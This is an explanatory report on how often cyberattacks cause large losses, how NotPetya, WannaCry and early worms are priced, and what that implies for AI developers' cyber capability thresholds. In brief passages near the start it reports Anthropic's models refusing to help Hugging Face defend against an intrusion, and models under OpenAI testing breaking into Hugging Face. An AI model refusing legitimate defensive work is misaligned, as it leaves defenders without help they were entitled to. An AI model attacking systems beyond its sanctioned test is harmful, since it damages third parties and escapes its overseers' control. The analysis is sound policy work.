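# How Often Cyberattacks Cause Catastrophic Harm, and What That Implies for AI Capability Thresholds

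## What base rates, severity and capability thresholds are

The companies that build the most capable AI models now hold some of them back, or sell them only to approved customers, because the models are good at breaking into computers. These companies fear more harm than any cyberattack has yet caused. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or an economic loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. NotPetya, the 2017 malware usually cited as the worst case so far, cost about $10 billion. A developer may therefore restrict a model because of the risk of an attack twenty or more times as costly as NotPetya. How much should the record of real attacks count in that decision?

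In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability in the company's policy. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it limited the most advanced cyber features to a group of testers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which followed in November, also went first to a small number of approved customers.

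A capability threshold can be too low as well as too high, because this sort of caution also hinders defenders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the intrusion, but they refused, and it had to turn to an open-source Chinese model.

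### The kinds of attack

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt the victim's files and demand money to unlock them. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. These figures don't include the cost of lost business and recovery. A wiper destroys data, with no offer to restore it.

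A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next without the attacker having to break into each, whatever it does on arrival. Its payload, the part that does the damage, can be ransomware or a wiper. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses the term "data-damaging worm" for one that wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on many machines. WannaCry, which spread in 2017, was a data-damaging worm.

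Espionage means stealing information, as in the SolarWinds operation of 2020. It can matter a great deal even when the harm is nearly impossible to price, as with China's 2015 theft of US security-clearance data on millions of people. Sabotage of industrial equipment is rarer. The standard examples are Stuxnet, a worm that attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

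Most of these attacks hit one organisation at a time. A widespread attack harms many organisations at once through one piece of malware or one campaign, and nearly all the debate about catastrophe is about this kind of attack.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that weakens its security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Once the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it can issue an update, called a patch, to fix it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Good exploits are scarce, and WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on ones that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Both worms were spreading within months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that the exploits were what the attackers had lacked, which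 helps explain why AI developers watch closely for models that can write them.

### Ten invented losses

A base rate is how many events of a given kind and severity have occurred per year in the past. Severity is the size of the harm from one event, measured in dollars, deaths or people affected. Suppose a country suffers ten widespread attacks in twenty years, costing 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 90, 200, 500 and 9,000 million dollars.

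Ten attacks in twenty years is a base rate of 0.5 a year. That number is nearly useless on its own, because an attack that causes $10 million in losses counts the same as one that causes $9 billion. The exceedance probability, which is the chance that a loss is larger than a stated amount, is more useful.

| Loss larger than | Attacks in the record | Share of attacks | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
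| $50 million | 5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| $100 million | 3 | 30% | 0.15 |
| $1 billion | 1 | 10% | 0.05 |
| $10 billion | 0 | 0% | 0 |

An exceedance probability can be per attack or per year, and confusing the two can lead to large errors. Here each attack has a 10% chance of costing more than $1 billion, and the country suffers one attack every two years, so the chance of such a loss in a given year is roughly 5%. If the country suffered a hundred attacks a year, the same 10% per attack would mean ten losses of more than $1 billion each year, on average.

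The ten losses add up to $10 billion, so the average attack cost $1 billion, but nine of the ten cost half that or less. The typical loss, measured by the median (five attacks cost less and five cost more), is $55 million, about one eighteenth of the average. Without the largest attack, the average falls to $111 million. Adding an eleventh attack costing $90 billion to the original ten would raise the average to about $9.1 billion, but the median only to $60 million.

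A distribution like this has what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. Here, a single attack accounts for 90% of it. Human height has no such tail, since the tallest of ten people never accounts for nine tenths of their combined height. The average and the median are both correct here, but they have different uses. A firm that wants to estimate its losses from a typical attack needs the median. A government that has to bear all the losses needs the expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. At 0.5 attacks a year and an average loss of $1 billion each, that is $500 million a year, of which $450 million comes from one event.

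The bottom row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because the absence of attacks costing more than $10 billion doesn't mean the chance of one is zero. If one attack in fifty cost $100 billion, a run of ten attacks would still include none of that size 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). Such attacks would add $2 billion, or twice the recorded average, to the true average loss per attack, and nobody could tell from the ten recorded figures.

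A short record with no $100 billion attacks is decent evidence against frequent attacks of that size but very poor evidence against rare ones. If one attack in three cost that much, there would be less than a 2% chance that a record of ten attacks included none of them.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have all published one, describes the basic structure these policies share in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The developer names the risks it worries about, sets thresholds, tests its models against them, and adds safeguards when a model crosses one. OpenAI's April 2025 policy has two levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" needs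 them while it is still in development. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the policy, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a framework requires further safeguards or assessment. One such ability is finding and exploiting zero-days without human help, which a developer can test for, at least roughly. OpenAI gave Astra twenty recently disclosed, serious vulnerabilities in a piece of browser software to see whether it could exploit them. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

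A risk threshold is the most harm, at a given probability, that someone judges society may accept. In aviation, for example, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template under which an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals do X dollars of damage by at most Y percentage points. The difficulty is in setting X and Y. Koessler and her colleagues consider risk thresholds the more principled kind of threshold, which makes sense because harm is what people ultimately care about.

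Developers still mostly use capability thresholds for cyber because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, capabilities are easier to measure and estimates of future risk are too uncertain to apply reliably. Some developers also use the computing power spent on training as a crude first filter, or describe a harmful outcome and assess how much the model would help bring it about. But a capability threshold doesn't specify how often attacks would happen or how much damage they would do in dollars. Judging whether the threshold is set sensibly requires estimating who would use the capability, how often they would try, how much damage a successful attack would do, and how much of this they could have done without AI. The increase in what an attacker can do with AI, compared with what they could do without it, is called uplift.

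Past attacks are relevant to all of those questions, but they cannot settle how much harm is too much. Published figures for that differ widely. Halstead and Righetti cite $1 billion in a Californian law and more than $100 billion in OpenAI's policy.

An OECD.AI post on the AI Action Summit, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, records an exchange about whether there is enough history to set thresholds. Some participants objected that AI systems are new and constantly changing, with limited data on past incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The objection only partly applies to cyber, because cyberattacks go back decades even though AI-enabled ones are recent.

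### Two views of the record

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent, finds the history of cyberattacks reassuring. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects loss estimates for twenty-four widespread attacks since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars, and calls their economic effects "manageable". His earlier *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* put the damage from cyber catastrophes at only $300 billion over 25 years, or $12 billion a year, and said the big one had probably already happened. Four more attacks within sixteen months did not change his mind, because together they cost $5.7 billion. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, he allows that such attacks may be getting more frequent but sees no sign of the cataclysm.

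Johansmeyer also argues that the low losses are not just luck, because cyber damage is reversible. After Hurricane Ida, repair crews had to work at tens of thousands of separate sites and had trouble reaching them, whereas much of the damage from malware is to data and software that technicians can restore. He is critical of using scenarios instead of counting past events. In two studies for the insurance market Lloyd's of London, the scenarios were a blackout costing $243 billion to more than $1 trillion and an attack on the financial system costing $3.5 trillion. The second figure is more than eleven times his total for a quarter of a century.

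John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has applied similar reasoning to AI. He told Transformer, for *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that the base rate of damage "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things". On this view, thresholds should be based on the historical record, and a developer that wants to plan for a $100 billion attack should explain how it would happen. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a grid attack would have to cut off power to some 100 million people for about a week to cause a loss of that size. The worst grid cyberattack so far caused roughly one ten-thousandth of that disruption.

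Halstead's second reason for calm was that AI models fell well short of the skill such attacks require. That reason is much weaker after Astra, but the argument from past damage does not depend on it.

The opposing view contains two claims that people often conflate. The first is that the worst events are missing from a short record, as in the invented example. The best evidence for this is near misses, attacks that did limited harm but could have done far more had a detail been different. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could plausibly have cost on the order of $100 billion. Halstead finds the base rate small, but this estimate is the strongest reason not to rely on it. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* also says that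 WannaCry could have been far worse, and that reliable information on truly extreme incidents is scarce. Johansmeyer would call some of this "a healthy dose of speculation", and he has a point, because a hypothetical loss is weaker evidence than one that happened. Still, an accident limited the harm from WannaCry, and that is a weak basis for a safety policy.

The other claim is that AI changes how attacks happen, so even a complete record of past attacks would describe conditions that no longer hold. "There isn't a database for it," the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told Transformer, and she worries that people may feel safer than they are. Developers reason similarly. OpenAI's policy allows for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites both the lack of historical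 data and the potential for unprecedented failures.

From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, and the recent major attacks have come from states. Halstead and Righetti's survey respondents estimated that there are about five top-tier states and 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. If AI gave those individuals the exploits that only top-tier states can now make, a base rate from the past fifteen years would be a poor guide to their attacks, because it mostly reflects attacks by states.

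Some of the change may reduce harm. The security technologist Bruce Schneier expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, because software makers will use it to find and fix flaws before release, though he finds the interim "kind of scary". Even if AI changes the process, the size of the change is uncertain and, over a long enough period, so is its direction.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Analysts can use statistics to learn something about rare events missing from a sample, but they need knowledge of attackers, defenders and models to judge how far the future will differ from the past. An analyst therefore starts with the historical record and considers AI later. The first step is to choose a unit of harm and estimate the economic loss from single attacks, using a severity ladder of $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion, with deaths counted separately. The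 analyst then counts widespread attacks since 1998 and separately measures the yearly total of ordinary cybercrime. Next, the analyst fits a curve to the largest losses to extend the count past the worst attack so far, and checks physical damage, deaths and state operations for harm that the dollar figures leave out. The analyst can then estimate yearly probabilities, including for sizes with no recorded attacks, and adjust them for what AI changes. The last step is to examine the thresholds that companies and legislators have already written and set one from the distribution of harm.

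## Choosing the unit of harm and pricing a single attack

Estimates of NotPetya's cost range from less than $3 billion to about $17 billion. Some of that gap comes from limited information, but much of it comes from people counting different losses. An analyst therefore has to decide what counts as harm before comparing attacks with each other or with a threshold.

### What counts as harm

The most basic choice is whether to measure harm per attack or per year, and for catastrophes the right unit is one attack or campaign. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world roughly $500 billion a year. They warn that this figure isn't comparable with the trigger in California's AI law, which concerns damage from a single incident. Fraud and ransomware could total $500 billion in a year without any single attack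 costing $1 billion. If the "hundreds of billions of dollars" in OpenAI's policy were read as a yearly total, the world would already be suffering severe harm every year.

Even the definition of a single attack needs a boundary. Someone estimating what the leak of the NSA's exploits cost would add together the losses from WannaCry and NotPetya, since both used those exploits. But the two count as separate attacks because North Korea launched WannaCry and Russia launched NotPetya, with different malware.

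Insured loss is the part that insurers pay. Its advantage is that insurers examine each claim before paying it, but it leaves out uninsured victims and costs that a policy didn't cover. Economic loss includes everyone affected, so it is the better measure of harm to society, but it is much harder to establish.

Economic loss includes direct costs, which fall on the organisations whose computers the malware infected, and indirect costs, which fall on their suppliers, their customers and the final consumers. A factory that can't get parts because its shipping company is offline loses money even if none of its own computers are infected. Companies often publish their direct costs, but indirect costs have to be estimated, usually with a model. *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator* (Dreyer, 2018) and *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) use input-output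 data, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Models of this kind start with the output that the victims failed to deliver and follow the shortage from industry to industry. The estimate depends heavily on how easily customers can find another supplier.

Adding up everybody's losses still overstates the harm, because the sales one firm loses often go to another. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) collects what companies reported about NotPetya. The German company Beiersdorf said that €35 million of its sales had only been delayed until the next quarter. The food company Mondelez put its damage at $180 million, of which $84 million went on investigating and restoring its networks. That $84 million is a loss to society, because the people who did the work could have been doing something else. The other $96 million was lost sales, some of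 which presumably went to other food companies. A threshold should be based on net social loss, which is what remains after subtracting other firms' gains, but the published estimates for NotPetya and WannaCry don't subtract them.

Deaths should be counted separately from dollar losses. A government can convert deaths into dollars at a standard value per life, but Halstead and Righetti point out that early reports from the UN's climate panel set that value in proportion to national income, so a death in a poor country counted for much less than one in a rich country. A combined total would also hide an attack that killed fifty hospital patients and cost only $20 million.

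Dollar losses can misrepresent the harm an attack does even when nobody dies. Ukraine had about three quarters of NotPetya's infections but at most $560 million of the losses, less than 6% of the commonly cited $10 billion total. Ukrainian incomes were a tenth to a twentieth of those in the other affected countries, which kept the dollar figure down. Losing a dollar hurts a poor household more than a rich one, so most of the harm to people's welfare may still have been in Ukraine.

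Other kinds of harm can't be sensibly priced. Halstead and Righetti leave geopolitical and national-security effects out of their estimates. They cite a US government review that lists the theft of security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management at $760 million. That figure can hardly include the files' value to Chinese intelligence. Analysts do better to describe such cases separately than to give them a figure that only looks comparable with the others.

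### The severity ladder

The severity ladder runs from $1 billion to $1 trillion, and each step is ten times the one before. An attack belongs on the highest step it reaches, so attacks costing $4 billion and $8 billion are both on the $1 billion step.

Each step is ten times the last because the data can't support finer steps. If an estimate is accurate to within a factor of three, which is optimistic for most cyberattacks, an attack estimated at $3 billion cost between $1 billion and $9 billion. That whole range falls on one step. If the steps only doubled ($1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion, $8 billion), the same attack could be on any of four. Steps of a hundred would misplace fewer attacks, but they would group WannaCry with an attack that cost $90 billion, which is too coarse for setting a threshold.

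The ladder is least reliable when an attack is near the boundary between two steps, as NotPetya is, because a small adjustment can then move it up or down a step.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting. It looked like ransomware and displayed a $300 ransom demand, but the attackers kept no record of the codes that would have unlocked the files. They wanted to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. NotPetya combined EternalBlue, a leaked American exploit, with a tool that takes passwords from a computer's memory, so it could spread from one unpatched machine to patched ones. It reached multinationals through their Ukrainian subsidiaries and spread to more than 60 countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs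 and 4,000 servers in ten days.

The usual estimate of the attack's cost, $10 billion, comes from the White House, specifically from Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time. Halstead and Righetti found no public calculation behind it. Johansmeyer considers it the most credible figure available, though he acknowledges that repetition in the popular press helped make it standard. He once told an insurance conference, off the cuff, that the cost was $8 billion.

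Writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer tried to trace the $10 billion to actual victims and could account for $4.9 billion. About $3 billion of that came from insurance data, including $1.7 billion for the drug company Merck. The rest came from losses at Maersk and FedEx and an official estimate for Ukraine. He assumes that the other named victims lost little, since large listed companies would probably have disclosed a serious loss.

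Even a single company's loss is hard to establish. Crosignani and colleagues put Merck's loss at $670 million, and *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* lists it at $870 million. Both are well below the insurance figure, so insured loss isn't reliably the smaller number for a single victim, though it may be for the total across all victims.

Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, produced the only academic estimate with a published method that Halstead and Righetti could find. They searched company filings and about 4,500 news articles for listed firms that NotPetya had hit directly. They left out firms in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies and hospitals. They also left out the French company Saint-Gobain because they lacked data on its customers before the attack. The remaining eight firms reported costs totaling $1.8 billion.

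They then used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight firms, and compared these with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. For example, a medical equipment maker that shipped with Maersk would be compared with a similar one that used a shipping line NotPetya hadn't hit. After the attack, the customers' operating profit fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison firms. Customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9%, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The eight firms' suppliers and the customers' own customers showed no significant loss. Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' lost profits at $7.3 billion, which brings the total to $9.1 billion.

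The $7.3 billion estimate deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The study's first version estimated $15 billion, as Roland (2020) reported in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*. The 95% confidence interval around the 1.3% is also wide, from about 0.1% to 2.5%. If the dollars scale in proportion, the loss could be anywhere from under $1 billion to about $14 billion.

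The conversion into dollars is odd, too. Crosignani and colleagues write that they combined the 1.3% with the number of customers, their average assets and their ratio of profit to assets. Their summary statistics imply that the customers together earned about $560 billion a year in operating profit, and 1.3% of that is $7.3 billion, which is apparently how they got their figure. But the 1.3% is a share of assets, not of profit. They note that for the median firm in the sample it amounts to a quarter of the year's profit. Applied to the customers' assets, about $9 trillion, it would come to nearly $120 billion a year. That is hard to believe, because an average over firms of all sizes may not hold for the largest firms, which own most of the assets. Crosignani and colleagues call their $7.3 billion figure conservative, but it is also much less precise than the decimal place suggests.

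Halstead and Righetti convert the $9.1 billion to $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars and ask whether it is likely to be too high or too low. It may be too high because rivals gained some of the lost business, and comparing affected firms with those rivals inflates the estimate further. Suppose an affected firm loses $10 million of profit and a rival gains $4 million of it. The comparison would show a loss of $14 million, but society has lost only $6 million.

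The estimate may also be too low because it leaves out Ukraine. If each infection there had cost as much as one elsewhere, including them would quadruple the total to about $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti adjust for Ukraine's lower incomes, so their total rises only to about $17 billion.

Halstead and Righetti's alternative estimate starts from Ukraine, whose finance minister put the damage at 0.5% of GDP, or $560 million. That is about $1,100 for each of some 500,000 infections. They scale this figure by income per person, so that an infection in Germany costs 17 times as much, then multiply by a rough count of infections in each country. The total is $2.6 billion.

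They trust this figure less, with good reason. The infection count comes from one anonymous expert, and the 0.5% is poorly sourced. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, traced it to a Ukrainian news site quoting an Associated Press article that no longer seems to be available. In that article, the minister offered the figure as the "boldest assumption". Johansmeyer thinks the damage in Ukraine could have been as low as $200 million, which would lower the worldwide estimate to about $1 billion.

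Scaling by national income also misses harm that spreads beyond the infected company. The method assumes that the damage from an infected computer in Denmark differs from the damage in Ukraine only because Denmark is richer, but the infected computers at Maersk halted ports around the world. The study of customers' profits is at least designed to measure such effects, so an estimate on the order of $10 billion seems more likely to be right than $2.6 billion.

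### WannaCry

WannaCry, which North Korea released a month after the exploits leaked, infected about 230,000 machines before the kill switch stopped its spread. The ladder records only the harm that occurred. The cost is usually put at $4 billion, although Reuters (2017) gave $8 billion two months after the attack. Halstead and Righetti trace both figures to the risk-modelling firm Cyence but could not find the calculation, so they made two estimates of their own.

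They get an upper limit of $4 billion by assuming that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000. WannaCry probably cost less per machine, because NotPetya wiped whole disks, while WannaCry mainly encrypted data files, which some victims found ways to recover.

The other estimate starts from an academic study that put WannaCry's cost to English hospitals and specialist clinics at £5.9 million. Halstead and Righetti scale this up to the whole National Health Service (NHS) and then to the world, and reach about $1 billion, though they have little confidence in the assumptions they used.

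The starting figure is also in dispute, because the UK health department estimated £92 million. If the world economy lost the same share of its output as the NHS lost of its budget, the global loss would be $4.4 billion or $68 billion, depending on the starting figure. The $68 billion figure works out to almost $300,000 per infected machine, so it is safe to discard. The NHS was one of the most prominent victims, so it is a poor sample of the world economy. Halstead and Righetti settle on $1 billion to $4 billion.

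### Placing the two attacks on the ladder

WannaCry is on the $1 billion step whether its harm is put at $1 billion, $4 billion or even $8 billion, but NotPetya's step depends on the unit of harm.

| What the estimate covers | NotPetya's cost | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Costs reported by eight firms | $1.8 billion | $1 billion |
| Ukrainian official figure, scaled to the world | $2.6 billion | $1 billion |
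| Losses found in insurance data | About $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Eight firms and their customers, in 2017 dollars | $9.1 billion | $1 billion |
| White House total | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Eight firms and their customers, in 2026 dollars | $12.4 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with Ukraine included | About $17 billion | $10 billion |

Counting insured rather than economic loss moves NotPetya down a step, and so does leaving out customers' losses. Inflation alone moves it up a step, because $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars is $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. Any count of past attacks therefore has to use a single price year. The Loop's *Surprising stats*, for instance, converts the White House figure to $11.9 billion in 2023 dollars.

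In his article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer calls NotPetya the most significant cyber event since 2008. If it is also the most expensive, the number of $10 billion attacks since then is either one or zero, depending on the unit of harm. NotPetya barely reaches the $10 billion step when its losses are counted in today's dollars and include indirect costs. An analyst who puts it there should check whether later results still hold if it is moved to a lower step.

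## Counting the costliest widespread attacks since 1998

NotPetya is the best-known expensive cyberattack, but Johansmeyer ranks it only tenth by cost since 1998. The nine above it are worms from 2000 to 2008, seven of which appeared before 2005. If the published costs of those worms are right, ten attacks in 27 years have cost at least $10 billion each, but there may have been only one if the figures are badly inflated.

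### Twenty-four events

Johansmeyer's dataset covers events that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected many victims. He adapted this rule from property insurance. He explains that US insurers call an event a catastrophe if it causes at least $25 million in insured losses and affects a "significant number" of insurers and policyholders. He gives no exact number of victims for cyber events, though Halstead and Righetti read his rule as requiring more than 10 to 25 affected companies. The dataset leaves out losses that fell on a single company, such as the $1.4 billion that a data breach cost the credit bureau Equifax. A rounder cut-off of $1 billion would have removed two events from an already small dataset.

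Johansmeyer found the events by searching the internet for lists of the worst attacks, then looked for more estimates until new sources only repeated old ones. He collected 93 estimates from 20 sources. The eight sources that cover the most events are popular list articles, including a post on HP's website about the ten worst viruses. Ten events have only one estimate or several identical ones, and the identical ones may all come from one lost original. In an earlier article, he called information on the methods behind these figures "virtually non-existent".

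Where estimates conflicted, he used his judgement. For SoBig, an email worm of 2003, some sources gave $30 billion and others gave $36 billion to $37.1 billion. He chose $37 billion because the higher group included the security firm Mi2g. He also relied on Mi2g to choose between about $9 billion and about $19 billion for Klez. Six of the eight estimates for MyDoom were $38 billion or $38.5 billion, so he set aside the other two, $4 billion and $22 billion. Estimates for ILOVEYOU started at $7.7 billion, and he chose $15 billion because three of the nine sources gave that figure. For Chernobyl, a virus of 1998, the only source put the damage between $250 million and "several billions". He chose $1 billion and called the choice "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

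For recent events, he chose low estimates instead. He put the MOVEit data theft of 2023 at $1 billion, although published estimates ran to $15.8 billion, and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 at $1.7 billion rather than $5.4 billion. He had reasons each time, and some of them are good, but he still tends to use the high estimate for early events and the low one for recent events.

Converting to 2025 dollars then nearly doubles the losses from 2003, so that SoBig's $37 billion becomes $73 billion.

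| Loss in 2025 dollars | 1998–2004 | 2005–2012 | 2013–2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 6 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| $800 million to $1 billion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All events | 14 | 3 | 7 | 24 |

SoBig and MyDoom were the costliest, at about $73 billion each, followed by Klez at $39.6 billion and ILOVEYOU at $32.3 billion. NotPetya, at $13 billion, is the only attack after 2008 to reach $10 billion.

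The empty top row is the most reliable part of the table, because no event reaches $100 billion even at its highest published estimate. NotPetya comes closest at about $74 billion, the top of a very wide range from Welburn and Strong that Johansmeyer discards as an outlier.

### The comparison with natural disasters

The 24 events cost $356 billion in total, while natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, used an earlier version of the dataset, in which 21 events cost $310 billion. He compared this with the $4.3 trillion that natural disasters cost from 1998 to 2021, nearly fourteen times as much. He concludes that economies can absorb cyber catastrophes, and that governments should therefore put more effort into fast recovery, put less into trying to prevent every attack, and be slow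 to promise insurers a public backstop.

The comparison holds for totals, but the disaster total combines many storms, floods and earthquakes. Single events are the better comparison because a threshold for severe harm usually concerns one event. Hurricane Ida cost more than $65 billion and Hurricane Ian about $100 billion. Losses from NotPetya were small by comparison, but those from SoBig and MyDoom were not, if the figures are right. Johansmeyer partly concedes this, writing that, on scale alone, cyber's equivalent of Hurricane Andrew, the 1992 storm that bankrupted eleven insurers, probably came in 2003 or 2004.

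The disaster figures are also much better. The reinsurers Munich Re and Swiss Re run databases that go back half a century, and they add their own data to what governments, scientists and the press report. Johansmeyer mostly had to choose among other people's numbers, few of which came with a calculation, though he says his process isn't very different from the reinsurers'.

An economy may well be able to absorb a $50 billion loss, but calling such a loss "manageable" doesn't establish how much an AI developer should be allowed to increase the chance of one.

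### Doubts about the early figures

The choice of loss figures for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen depended on Mi2g's estimates. These four attacks account for more than $200 billion of the $356 billion total. Mi2g used a private model that outsiders could not check, and critics accused it of inflating damage to attract press and customers' attention. Johansmeyer discusses the criticism but still finds the firm credible. He infers that it had some method, though it published none, and suggests that criticism from other experts may be the best sign of its credibility.

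Halstead and Righetti checked one of his sources, a congressional hearing on computer viruses in November 2003. Estimates of SoBig's damage in the hearing's testimony and documents ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. SoBig, the costliest cyberattack in the dataset, may therefore have cost $73 billion or slightly less than $1 billion in 2025 dollars.

Melissa, a 1999 worm, has a similar problem. One source puts its damage at more than $1 billion, but its creator admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million. Johansmeyer discards the $80 million figure, which the FBI also gives, as an outlier. The plea figure may be a minimum, but the prosecution and the defense both had to accept it.

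SoBig infected tens of millions of machines, sent spam and clogged company networks. A $37 billion loss would be roughly $1,000 per machine. That isn't impossible, since some companies had to slow or stop their systems, but it is a lot for a worm that did not destroy data.

Halstead and Righetti also check how fast the damage grew. On Mi2g's figures, the cost of significant attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. The FBI and the Computer Security Institute surveyed hundreds of American IT staff about their organisations' losses, which rose 1.6-fold over the same years. If the dataset's 1999 figure had grown by that much, the 2003 figure would be about $4 billion instead of $120 billion.

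This calculation is rough, and probably too harsh. The dataset has one event in 1999 and five in 2003, and a survey of everyday losses could easily miss a jump in worm damage. The calculation also starts from the Melissa figure, which Halstead and Righetti distrust. Overall, they judge that the figures from before 2005 could be ten or more times too high. This judgement doesn't depend on the survey, because the estimates for SoBig alone differ by a factor of sixty.

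Johansmeyer replies that any exaggeration strengthens his case, because if even inflated losses are small compared with those from natural disasters, the true losses must be smaller still. He is right about the total cost of past attacks.

But he also claims that the frequency and severity of these events have "declined precipitously since 1998", and suggests that the field's growing maturity explains the decline. Inflated early figures could create the appearance of a decline even if none happened. The table below shows the dataset with losses from 1998 to 2004 divided by ten, as Halstead and Righetti think possible, and by thirty, as the survey implies for 2003.

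| Losses from 1998–2004 | Events of $10 billion or more, 1998–2024 | Average yearly loss, 1998–2004 | Average yearly loss, 2009–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | $42 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Divided by 10 | 3 | $4.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Divided by 30 | 3 | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion |

According to the published figures, yearly losses fell by a factor of 27. If the early losses are divided by ten, the decline is less than threefold, and if they are divided by thirty, there is no decline. Losses may well have fallen, since individual hackers no longer release a major worm every few months, but the estimated size of the decline depends almost entirely on figures that nobody can check.

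The number of $10 billion events is just as sensitive to errors in the cost estimates. If the estimates for the seven events before 2005 are ten times too high, all seven drop to the $1 billion step. Two of the other three are doubtful. Storm Worm's $10 billion comes from one source. Conficker infected millions of computers in 2008, but according to Halstead and Righetti its makers never used it for a significant attack, which is hard to reconcile with $9.1 billion of damage. The third, NotPetya, is on the $10 billion step, but its place there depends on counting customers' losses in today's dollars.

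The low count is probably closer to the truth, but nobody has produced better figures for the early worms, so an analyst should run later calculations with both ten events and one. Both counts include only one event since 2009.

### The events of 2023 and 2024

Only three events in the dataset fall between 2009 and 2022, but the next two years had four: MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK and CrowdStrike. Johansmeyer takes them as a sign that cyber catastrophes are becoming smaller but seemingly more frequent. Better records may explain part of the rise. Johansmeyer acknowledges that smaller events tend not to get public attention. Two of the four cost about $1 billion, just enough to be included, and an event of that size in 2010 might never have attracted a published estimate.

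All four belong on the $1 billion step by his figures, but the figures don't measure the same thing. Change Healthcare processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies. Its $1.6 billion entry is the top of the range that its parent company, UnitedHealth, expected to lose in 2024, so it leaves out what the hospitals and pharmacies lost. The $1 billion entry for CDK, which supplies software to car dealers, is an estimate of what the dealers lost. A consistent count of economic loss would include both kinds of cost for both attacks, so the true figures are probably higher.

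MOVEit is the only one of the four that might belong a step higher. Criminals stole data from organisations that used this file-transfer program. The loss estimates of $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion come from multiplying the number of stolen records by $165, a standard cost per record from IBM. Johansmeyer tests this formula on two victims that each lost 1.2 million records, which implies a loss of $198 million each. For the reinsurer Wilton Re, that would be nearly 80% of a year's life and health premiums, and the company announced no such loss. For the software company Nuance, it would be about twice its inflation-adjusted loss from NotPetya. Insurers told Johansmeyer that insured losses were about $700 million and the total economic loss was less than $1 billion. His low figure is convincing, although it relies on informal interviews that nobody else can examine.

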